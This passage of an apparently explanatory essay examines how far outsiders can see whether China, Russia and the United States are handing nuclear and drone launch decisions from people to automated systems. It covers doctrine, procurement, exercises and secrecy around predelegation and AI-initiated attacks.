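China's move towards early-warning counterstrike shows which of these signs can be seen from abroad. Doctrine is partly visible. For example, an army textbook from 2013 allowed for firing before incoming warheads arrived. Procurement is the most visible, because commercial satellites can photograph silo fields and governments can track warning satellites. Exercises are sometimes visible, including the rapid launches of December 2024. These signs suggest that China's leaders may have less time to decide in future, but none of them shows a machine taking over a decision.

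Almost nothing is public about staffing, training or oversight in China. The country has no equivalent of the US Government Accountability Office, its legislators don't write open letters to the defence minister, and companies don't sue the army over contracts. Outsiders don't know how many officers assess a warning, how long they have in drills, or whether any of them has ever overruled the software.

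For Russia, the best evidence of a lost decision point came from the wreckage of the drones in Zaporizhzhia, after people had died. Outsiders learned about Perimeter only years after it entered service in 1985. A lack of signs in either country is therefore weak evidence that people still make the decisions.

Secrecy also hides many of these signs in the United States. Eisenhower's predelegation, the largest transfer of nuclear authority in the 1950s, stayed secret for more than two decades. Trump's June memorandum called for a classified annex, and the corrected counter-drone memo became public because a reporter saw a copy. The Pentagon used to publish its targeting doctrine, sometimes after freedom-of-information requests, but the newest public version dates from 2018. That version has no chapter on AI initiating attacks, and outsiders would still be relying on it without Bloomberg's report.
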